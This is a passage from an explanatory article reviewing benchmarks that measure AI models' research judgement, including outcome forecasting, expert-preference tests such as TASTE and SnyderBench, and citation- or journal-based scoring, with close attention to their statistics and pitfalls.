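In whole numbers, that is 22 pairs against 29. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system alone runs from about 50% to 77%, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. The best expert in each topic reached 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their scores on these same pairs, which inflates that figure. For a test builder, the more useful finding is that specialists voting on their own topics did no better than chance. When the expert baseline is that low, "better than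 experts" is a weak claim, and the system's margin over chance is more informative.

Wen and colleagues then tested the system on unpublished ideas. An earlier study had paid researchers to implement 35 new prompting methods, about half from a language model and half from human experts, at an average of 103 hours each. Wen and colleagues paired each method with the baseline it was meant to beat and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Leaked results can't explain this score, but chance could, because the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78% and so includes the 50% expected from guessing. A system that always chose the baseline would also have scored well if most of the new methods had failed, and Wen and colleagues don't report how many did.

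### Small models and single benchmarks

A majority vote over benchmarks hides when an idea works well for one purpose and badly for another. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) avoids this by predicting the outcome on one named benchmark at a time. Its 11,488 pairs come from the public leaderboards of the website Papers with Code, and the models it trained have only 8 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of the open model Qwen3-8B and of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, with flipped answers counted as wrong.

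| Model | Language-processing pairs | Pairs from other fields | Wen and colleagues' test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give only the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason before answering | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

The small models easily beat GPT-5 on the kind of pair they had trained on, but their advantage mostly disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. The change of field may not be the only reason. The test on other fields includes pairs with close results, which the main test leaves out. It also uses only results from 2024 onwards, whereas the training and test pairs in language processing cover the same years. GPT-5 had no special training on either set and its score still fell by 15 points, so the pairs from other fields are probably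 harder for any model.

The last column is better evidence of transfer because none of those ideas appear in the training set. Mule and colleagues compare their 67.5% with GPT-4.1's score before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system is a fairer comparison, and its score of 77% is well above the small model's.

### Earlier tests in neuroscience and other sciences

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, which made prediction tests of this kind widely known. It contains 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each paired with a copy in which a neuroscientist has changed the result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. The task is to pick the real one. Language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. To determine a model's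 choice, the researchers calculated the *perplexity* of both abstracts, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, and took the one with the lower score.

The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were evidently also using the methods and background. But Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. These models did as well on reversed BrainBench abstracts as ordinary ones did on normal text, and the largest, with 774 million parameters, beat the experts. Nobody would use a model that small to plan a study, so recognising which result fits an abstract evidently doesn't require most of a working scientist's skills.

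Scores are far lower when the test doesn't supply two candidate results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which require a number or a written answer. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 80% of the time on the outcomes they rated most predictable and 5% on those they rated least predictable, while the models stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. A researcher can skip an experiment only if she knows her forecast is reliable, so a test of intuition should ask for confidence as well as an answer.

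### Predicting the score itself

A model can pick a winner without knowing by how much it wins, so Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the actual validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. The model read the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores.

Suppose that the first three experiments in a data-selection run had losses of 4.00, 3.70 and 3.80. (These numbers are invented.) The score changed by 0.30 and then by 0.10, an average of 0.20. A model predicts 3.60 for the fourth experiment, and the result is 3.64. Its *scaled error* is the size of its mistake divided by the average change so far:

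$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{|3.60 - 3.64|}{0.20} = 0.2$$

Repeating the last score, 3.80, would give an error of 0.8, and repeating the best score so far, 3.70, would give 0.3. If the fourth experiment had gone badly wrong and ended at 4.60, the model's error would be 5, but Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few very large errors don't dominate the average. They average the errors within each task and then across the four tasks. Dividing by earlier changes lets them combine tasks with different metrics.

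Across the real experiments, forecasting a repeat of the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and forecasting a repeat of the best score gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would still have some error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this minimum error at 0.211. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because two correct implementations of the same description can also give different results.

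Models' error is now near 0.41, about halfway between the last-score baseline and the floor. It has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, while the compute multiplier rose far more steeply over a slightly longer period. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but better forecasts of individual scores probably explain only part of the multiplier's rise. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human forecasts, so we don't know whether 0.41 would be good for an expert.

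How well a model predicts also depends on whether it has seen records of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions in nine research settings, from pretraining to making models run faster. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the experiments matches the real order and 0 when the two are unrelated. In five of the settings, showing Claude Opus 5 records from the same setting raised its average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of these five, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89. When a test supplies records, it measures how well a model learns from results as well as the intuition it brings to the problem. TasteVal's prediction experiment supplies records, so its errors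 should not be compared with those from a test without them.

### How a prediction score can mislead

As in any retrospective test, contamination is a risk, and results can also leak through a search tool or a description that still reveals them. Besides setting cut-off dates, a test builder can check whether accuracy is higher on older items, which are more likely to have leaked. The BrainBench researchers found no such difference between items from early and late 2023.

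Publication bias is harder to remove. Researchers mostly publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so in pairs from papers the newer idea usually wins, and a model can score well by spotting which idea is newer. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting how well "always pick the newer idea" would do, and by separately scoring the pairs in which the older idea won. Wen and colleagues scored those pairs separately and found little difference in their system's accuracy. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all of their trained models strongly favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. One model justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

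A test can also avoid published results entirely. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight small data-science problems. Half were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to seem plausible but make it worse. The researchers ran all of them, so the data included failures. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five forecasters, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or get worse for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. The researchers ran each change only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error was noise.

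One of Opus 5.5's best predictions shows why individual cases are worth reading. The task was to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed, and one proposal was to tell the model whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement. It had presumably detected a flaw in the dataset, since a known giver almost proves that somebody gave. Detecting that flaw is useful, but it isn't the same as recognising a good research idea.

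The wording of a description can also reveal the answer. For example, a model might favour whichever idea is longer or more mathematical. Wen and colleagues tested for length and recency, and they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas to see whether the system's predictions would change. They also used a language model to generate 289 other possible cues from differences between the ideas the system preferred and those it rejected. For each cue, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the cue favoured the winning idea with its accuracy on pairs where the cue favoured the losing one. A system that relied entirely on one cue would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The averages were 81.3% and 68.5%, so these cues may have helped, but they can't account for most of the accuracy. Mathematical complexity made a difference of only six percentage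 points.

Another check is to remove information that an honest forecaster would need. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models which of two programs for the same machine-learning task would perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.3% of the pairs when it had a report on the data and on 56.7% when it had only the task and the code. With a report on unrelated data it scored 56.8%, so the report helped because of its content. Always choosing the more complex program was right on 50.8%. More than half of the model's margin over chance therefore came from the task and the code alone. Without this check, a benchmark builder might have credited the whole margin to an understanding of the data.

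### Choosing from a list and proposing the ideas

In most of these tests, the model compares two candidates that somebody else chose, which is an unusually easy form of the decision. When Zheng and colleagues asked for the best program from a longer list, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 31.1%. Chance accuracy is also lower with a longer list, but a researcher with twenty candidates has to choose from all of them. Wang and colleagues came closer to this situation by having models choose three experiments out of sixteen. The gain lost by missing the best candidate was 58% smaller on average when models had past records from the same setting.

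Better predictions can also help a research agent. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used a predictor to decide which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first. But a predictor that works on one collection of ideas may fail on another. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a predictor with a fixed set of records to train a model to propose experiments, and the predictor's rankings of the new proposals eventually became worse than random.

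Nobody has shown that a model which predicts well also proposes well. A model could pick the winner of every pair and still never think of an idea that wasn't on the list, like the twenty-first candidate in the long-documents example. Bansal and colleagues provide a rare comparison, because two models in their study did both tasks and predicted about equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. Yet when asked for changes that would improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 62%. The success rate is an imperfect measure of proposing, since a model can raise it by suggesting small, safe changes. Finding out whether Fable 5.1 had better ideas would require comparing how much each model's best proposals improved the score for the same computing time.

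## Scoring judgement by agreement with experts

Prediction tests need a result to check against, and many research decisions will never produce one. For example, a proposal might be to study how a future AI system could hide its intentions from the people overseeing it. That system doesn't exist yet, and experiments on today's models can't settle how it would behave. Funders still have to choose between such proposals, and they usually ask experienced researchers which one they prefer.

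In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) turned that practice into a benchmark for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI. They score against human judgement because the hardest questions in the field can't be scored any other way. Where an easier check exists, test builders should use it. If both experiments being compared can be run in a week, for example, the results are worth more than ten opinions. Journal decisions also record expert judgement and are free to collect, but they come after the work is finished and depend on how well it was carried out.

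Experts often disagree, so a benchmark builder has to establish that the experts' preference labels contain some shared judgement before scoring any model against them.

### Collecting the preferences

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a question that could have prompted each one. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well on benchmarks but new attacks keep getting through in real use. For each of the 45 questions they kept, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, reduced these to three, giving 135 proposals in total of roughly 250 words each.

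Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher gave each of the question's three proposals an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in those scores as weak, medium or strong. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, 3 meant something a trainee researcher might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant a proposal worthy of a full-time researcher. The instructions told raters to overlook easily fixed faults, such as a poor choice of dataset, and not to reward a proposal for answering the question closely, since all of the proposals did that well enough.

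After rating alone, the four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each researcher revised their own scores. The two pairs did not discuss the question with each other, so one pair's scores can serve as a check on the other's. Agreement within a pair would have been a poor check because it would partly reflect persuasion.

### What discussion and filtering add

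The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50%.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
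| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark, including pairs from different questions | 77% | 85 |

Discussion alone did not increase agreement, and strong confidence alone increased it only slightly. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues combined the two. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the gain doesn't seem to come from pooling two opinions. However, the 68% is based on 58 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 80%, and it is the highest of the six combinations of confidence level and discussion stage. All seven researchers who contributed to that figure agreed more with the other pair than they had when rating alone, but four of them contributed four comparisons or fewer.

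The recorded discussions help explain why talking could matter. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up these problems, which account for about a third of the cases. But another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple first check on whether attacks leave traces inside a model, but her partner thought the idea unoriginal, and they agreed to differ.

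Skipping these steps can produce a misleading result. In a separate exercise, the same team had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. The model-written proposals won about half the time, but this is not good evidence that they matched the human ones, because the raters agreed with one another only about half the time. The win rate would probably have been close to 50% whichever proposals were better.

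Requiring strong confidence and a two-point gap left only 19 pairs of proposals written for the same question. Baig and colleagues got more by pairing proposals written for different questions, since all proposals were scored on the same scale. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from the researchers who had scored it and counted the higher score as the preference. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs, including 74 that matched proposals from different questions.

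The 77% depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removed. Removing pairs at random gave results from 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals.

### Agreement as a ceiling

Imperfect labels limit how well even a perfect model can score. Suppose that every pair contains a proposal that really is better, and that two raters each pick it with probability $q$. If they err independently and equally often, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

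$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.87$$

A model that always chose the better proposal would then match the labels 87% of the time, and a model as good as one rater would match them 77%. By the same formula, the original 53% agreement implies that each rater was right on only 62% of pairs. With those labels, telling a perfect model from a mediocre one would have required a very large test.

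Both assumptions are doubtful for TASTE. The labels come from researchers who felt strongly and saw a wide gap, whereas the researchers checking them could have any level of confidence. If the checkers were right 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and the ceiling would be higher. Shared errors would lower the ceiling, because they raise agreement between raters without making the labels more accurate. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose points for avoiding those errors.

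The formula also assumes there is a right answer. If two researchers value different things, a model could beat the ceiling by learning whose label it has to predict. That is a real possibility here, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and that researcher and two others together supplied 79.

### Nineteen models on ninety-two pairs

In the standard test, the model reads the researchers' instructions and two proposals, then estimates the probability that a particular researcher scored the first one higher. Baig and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, followed by the Chinese open model Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

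The standard error of Fable 5's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 percentage points. A model that guessed would land between roughly 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, and every model did. Fable 5 is at the very edge of that range, but with 19 models in the test, one score at the edge wouldn't be surprising even if they had all guessed. The true uncertainty is larger still, since the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals. To separate two models whose scores differ by 5 points, a test would need about 770 independent pairs, or fewer if the two models tend to miss the same ones.

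Small changes to the prompt also reorder the models. Asking for the model's own preference instead of a prediction about a researcher raised Opus 5 from 51% to 62% and left Fable 5 at 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past ratings raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' written explanations that many models used the examples crudely. One explanation described a researcher as a conservative scorer who marked down anything that relied on synthetic data. They left the examples out of the standard test, which makes sense if the aim is to measure research judgement rather than skill at imitating a particular researcher.

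### Why proposals for the same question were harder

Fable 5's overall score hides a large difference between the two kinds of pair.

| Fable 5's accuracy | Question shown | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 74 pairs from different questions | 69% | 61% |
| 18 pairs from the same question | 31% | 47% |

Baig and colleagues attribute the low score on same-question pairs to models following instructions too closely. The instructions told raters to judge the research, and a proposal can answer its question faithfully and still be dull research. Yet when two proposals shared a question, five leading models, including Fable 5, based 42% of their explanations mainly on which proposal answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points on average.

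This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only part of the difference. With the question hidden, Fable 5 was still no better than chance on same-question pairs, though 18 pairs are too few to say much about any one model. Its accuracy on the other pairs also fell, from 69% to 61%, so seeing the questions may have helped it there, perhaps because some were about topics that the researchers considered more important. Recognizing important topics would not help a research manager choose between three answers to the same need, so such a benchmark should report scores for the two kinds of pairs separately.

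In a further experiment, Baig and colleagues had the same five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51 and hardly at all with their own. The models could apparently recognise something that the researchers liked, but gave it little weight when choosing.

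### Ten minutes per proposal

Four objections apply to tests of this kind, and three of them apply to TASTE. One is that the judgements were rushed. The experts had 90 minutes to rate fifteen proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, which left six minutes to read and rate each proposal and four to discuss it. The models worked without web search, and most wrote a few thousand tokens or fewer. More effort helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but it was the only model that clearly improved both at comparing pairs and at scoring proposals one at a time.

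Reviewers can miss a lot in a short review. In December 2025, the TASTE team entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship. The reviewers didn't know that a model had written them. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed anything unusual about either. The team believes models can produce some proposals that look comparable to human ones in a review of up to 30 minutes, partly because of the proposals' real quality and partly because of the limits of a quick review.

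The slow alternative is an in-depth review, such as Kirgis and colleagues got from the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers in their study. One of these researchers, Viet Nguyen, saw that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. A rater with six minutes might well have missed that error. But each paper had only one reviewer, so we can't calculate how often a second would have agreed. A sensible compromise would be to collect quick ratings for the whole test, then give several experts a day each with a small random sample and see how many labels change.

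The time limits also affect the comparison with humans. The 77% figure is for researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, on pairs that one of them felt strongly about. Before discussion, no group of researchers clearly beat chance. The models had no partner and could not skip pairs they were unsure about. TASTE therefore doesn't show that a researcher reading alone would beat Fable 5. A fairer test would let models discuss and revise too, and compare both sides on the pairs where each is confident.

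### Shared fashions and missing disagreements

Experts can also agree because they belong to the same research community. All ten raters came through two AI safety organisations, the training programme MATS and the research centre Constellation. The proposals derive from Anthropic's fellowship, and the selection process favoured those that resembled the human-written originals. The top mark on the scale refers to the level of a fellowship mentor and to work suited to Anthropic's research blog. A high score on TASTE would show that a model shares the preferences of one research community, which is useful to a laboratory that wants to save that community's time. It would be weaker evidence that the model could recognise a good idea that the community had overlooked.

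Adding more raters from the same places would not fix this, but a builder could recruit some from a rival school of thought and report agreement within and between the groups. If agreement were much lower between the groups than within them, the labels would be measuring allegiance as well as quality. The builder could also run a few of the proposals, including some that the raters disliked, as a check that doesn't depend on opinion.

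Filtering creates a different problem by removing difficult decisions. Four raters and three possible pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions make 540 potential judgements, but only 19 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. The filters rightly removed misreadings and guesses, but they also removed cases where two well-informed researchers expected different things from an experiment. People admire researchers with good taste in large part for choosing well in those cases.

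Even after filtering, most of the outside ratings contradicted the label on 16 of the 92 pairs. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of those pairs and on 64% of the 63 pairs where the outside ratings supported it. With more raters per pair, a benchmark builder could keep the contested pairs and score the model's probability against the split among raters. If six experts in ten preferred the first proposal, a model that answered 60% would score higher than one that answered 95%. This would reward a model for knowing where experts disagree, but it wouldn't show which experts were right.

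### SnyderBench: study design and choice of question

TASTE gives the question and the method a single score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, scored them separately in political science. Their test, SnyderBench, compares proposals from AI models with published work by James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's doctoral adviser.

Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each wrote 15 proposals for a study of cause and effect in American politics. The models received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. More than 260 of the proposals were usable. Graders compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models, and others were PhD candidates in American politics chosen because they did not know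 Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important in American politics.

GPT-4's designs beat those in Snyder's papers in only 9% of comparisons. Early models tended to suggest simple designs, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. Those states may differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of the policy's effect. Almost every model released since January 2026 has beaten Snyder's papers on design, which almost no earlier model did. The newer models look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or timing exposes similar people or places to different conditions.

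Choice of question improved much less. Hall and Myers report that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions than Snyder's, and that graders often found the models' questions substantially less valuable. They suggest that either the models haven't learned what makes a political question important, or the quality of a question isn't a stable thing that anyone could learn. They don't yet know which is right, but they think their results point towards the second, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better.

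That lack of agreement makes the result on questions hard to interpret. If the grades were random, each side would win about half the comparisons. A consistent loss for the models would mean that at least some graders shared a standard, and it matters whether those graders were the PhD candidates or the language models. A repeat of the test would be easier to interpret if it reported win rates and agreement separately for the two groups.

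Language-model graders have biases of their own. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), two automated judges rated human and AI-written hypotheses for 5,000 research problems. Both judges rated the AI hypotheses as more novel, one by 18% and the other by 53%, but found almost no difference in feasibility. These ratings don't establish that the AI hypotheses really were more novel. A similar bias in SnyderBench would favour the models, so it could inflate their results on design but would not explain their weak results on questions.

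### One political scientist as the reference

The remaining objection is that SnyderBench uses a single human reference. A win over Snyder's papers is impressive because of his reputation, but many of them are decades old, and graders may hold them to today's standards. A published paper also has to use data that its author could get, whereas a proposal can rely on a natural experiment that turns out not to exist. Nobody ran the models' studies, so part of their lead in design could disappear once someone searched the archives for the data. Hall and Myers say they would like to test the models against ideas that Snyder hasn't yet published, which would put both sides at the same stage.

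*A Society of AI Scientists*, as summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, found a similar split using a broader set of human work for comparison. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies, which raters compared blind with recent preprints by human researchers. The raters scored the agents' work higher on rigour and measured claims, but lower on novelty and significance. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Snyder's papers, although the agents' studies were finished work rather than proposals.

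A control comparison would help settle what SnyderBench's second question measures. The same graders could compare Snyder's papers with ordinary papers from the same field, again without names. If his questions won consistently, that would show that the graders can recognise a good question and that the models failed for lack of taste. If his questions won only half the time, the test could not detect good taste in a model either.

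## Scoring ideas by what the research community did later

Expert ratings are hard to use when the experts disagree, as SnyderBench's graders did about research questions. But researchers also show what they value by which papers they cite, which articles they accept as editors, and which questions they spend months working on. Test builders can use the record of these choices without asking anyone for a rating.

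The usual method is to choose a cutoff date, ask a model for a judgement or a proposal based on the literature up to then, and compare its answer with what researchers later cited, accepted or wrote. The model should have no information from after the cutoff, which is hard to guarantee. The later record reflects popularity as well as quality, so a model can lose marks for an idea that nobody else had.

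### Predicting which papers people will cite

TastyBench, the LessWrong post by Mahajan and colleagues, uses *citation velocity*, the rate at which a paper gains citations per month. They collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results. A judge model then compared the ideas in pairs, and its choices produced a ranking by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. The test score is the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

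Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly. Telling them that only citation velocity mattered made no difference, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 only when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

Mahajan and colleagues call citation velocity a flawed metric and suspect that the short summaries left out details a judge would need. They are confident that these models do not have superhuman taste, but they do not claim that it is worse than a person's. The choice of papers may also have lowered the scores. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the set included no failures and the judge had to tell good papers from very good ones.

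Even a perfect judge of ideas would not reach a correlation of 1 with citation counts, because citations also depend on other things. Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citation counts reflect the visibility of the author and laboratory, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than the quality of the research. A judge given a summary without names can't see most of those factors.

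### Matching a model's own ideas to later papers

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, extended the method to ideas that a model writes itself. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 research ideas on ten AI topics as if it were June 2023. For half of them it read a recent paper and searched the earlier literature, while for the other half it had only the name of the topic. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months and kept up to 20 whose text was similar enough. Each matching paper $p$ has an impact of

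$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the impact of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

Ideas written with the search tool averaged 0.297 on HindSight, and the others averaged 0.119. A judge model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang takes this as evidence that judge models miss real impact, but most of the gap comes from how often the ideas matched any paper, which was 81% with search and 42% without. Among the ideas that did match, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.28. The median score with search was 0.403, and a paper gets 0.4 just for appearing at a leading conference, so citations almost certainly added next to nothing to the typical score. HindSight therefore measures whether an idea resembles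 any paper at a leading conference more than it measures the idea's impact.

The result also depends on how similar a match must be. The advantage of searching was 1.1-fold at a loose threshold and 3.8-fold at a strict one. The same idea could also score higher in a crowded topic, because all ten topics share one citation scale. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only papers from the same field and period.

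### Predicting which journal accepted a study

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journal acceptance rather than citations, which accumulate for years after somebody decides that an idea deserves attention. They chose acceptance because it records such a decision directly. They took articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and reduced each to a pitch containing only its research question and theory. The task is to predict from the pitch whether the article appeared in an exceptional, strong, fair or limited journal. For management research, experts on the team sorted 19 journals into these tiers and built a test with 30 pitches from each tier.

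| Evaluator of the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| The same juniors, majority vote on 103 pitches without a tie | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same experts, majority vote on 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
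| Four models fine-tuned on earlier articles and their tiers | 55.0–59.2% |

The frontier models' 31% understates their ability. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%. These models could often tell a stronger pitch from a weaker one, but they misjudged the cutoffs between management journal tiers.

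Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about chance to 55.0% on the four tiers, but only from 76.0% to 84.3% on pairs. Much of the gain on the main test therefore probably came from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. The experts had no comparable training, and they too agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tier.

Fine-tuned models did best in psychology, at 85.5%, and worst in public administration, at 55.0%. This may be because they learned which subjects and phrasings particular journals favour. When Gong and colleagues cut the management pitches down to short statements, the smallest GPT model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. Testing on journals that were absent from the training data would help separate a sense of quality from familiarity with the journals.

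Each article also gets its journal's label, so a dull study in a top journal counts as exceptional. The pitches leave out the methods and results, which the editors saw. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on such records may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the content of proposals with that of later papers. They chose four areas of AI research: machine learning systems (making models more efficient to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, they collected between 30,264 and 94,674 papers published by the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with the area's papers from January to August 2026, which numbered 1,136 for automated research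 and 5,188 for machine learning systems.

A language-model agent searches the frozen collection and writes one proposal in at most 20 steps. Six models did this under four conditions: no direction, an assigned topic, a summary of what the field had worked on in 2025, or an assigned topic plus access to other agents' proposals. Each combination of model, condition and area produced 300 proposals, and further experiments brought the total above 90,000.

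The first measure, *citation matching*, compares the papers cited by a proposal with those cited by a 2026 paper. If a proposal cites 20 papers from the collection, a 2026 paper cites 30, and they have 10 in common, the overlap is 10 out of 40 different papers, or 25%. Zhong and colleagues find the closest 2026 paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every 2026 paper, average the overlaps in each direction, and combine the two averages with a harmonic mean. Three hundred proposals about one narrow subject could score well in the first direction but would score badly in the second.

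*Idea matching* uses summaries with five slots: contribution type (such as a method or a dataset), problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program retrieves the five most similar proposals, and a judge model decides slot by slot whether any of them agrees with the paper. Rare agreements count for more. If a share $p_i$ of human papers match another human paper on slot $i$, that slot has the weight

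$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

Zhong and colleagues calculate the human level by comparing each 2026 paper with the five other 2026 papers most similar to it. The table shows this calculation for machine learning systems. The published results give the shares for four slots but not for contribution type, where a share of about 95% reproduces the published total.

| Slot | Share of papers matched | Weight | Share × weight |
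|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.32% | 1.82 | 0.515 |
| Motivation | 42.58% | 1.23 | 0.524 |
| Proposed approach | 3.99% | 4.65 | 0.185 |
| Research plan | 7.21% | 3.79 | 0.274 |
| Contribution type | about 95% | 0.07 | 0.070 |
| Total | | 11.56 | 1.568 |

$$\frac{1.568}{11.56} = 0.1356$$

Human papers match one another only 13.56% of the time, and 96% of them share an approach with none of their five neighbours. A score of 100% would mean that the proposals had anticipated every paper down to its research plan, which no research community does for itself. A model's score is therefore more useful when expressed as a share of the human level. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout scored 5.95% when its agents could read one another's proposals, which is 44% of the human level. K2 Horizon, a much newer model, scored 1.19% with assigned topics, which is 9% of the human level. Across all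 models, conditions and areas, the averages are about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas.

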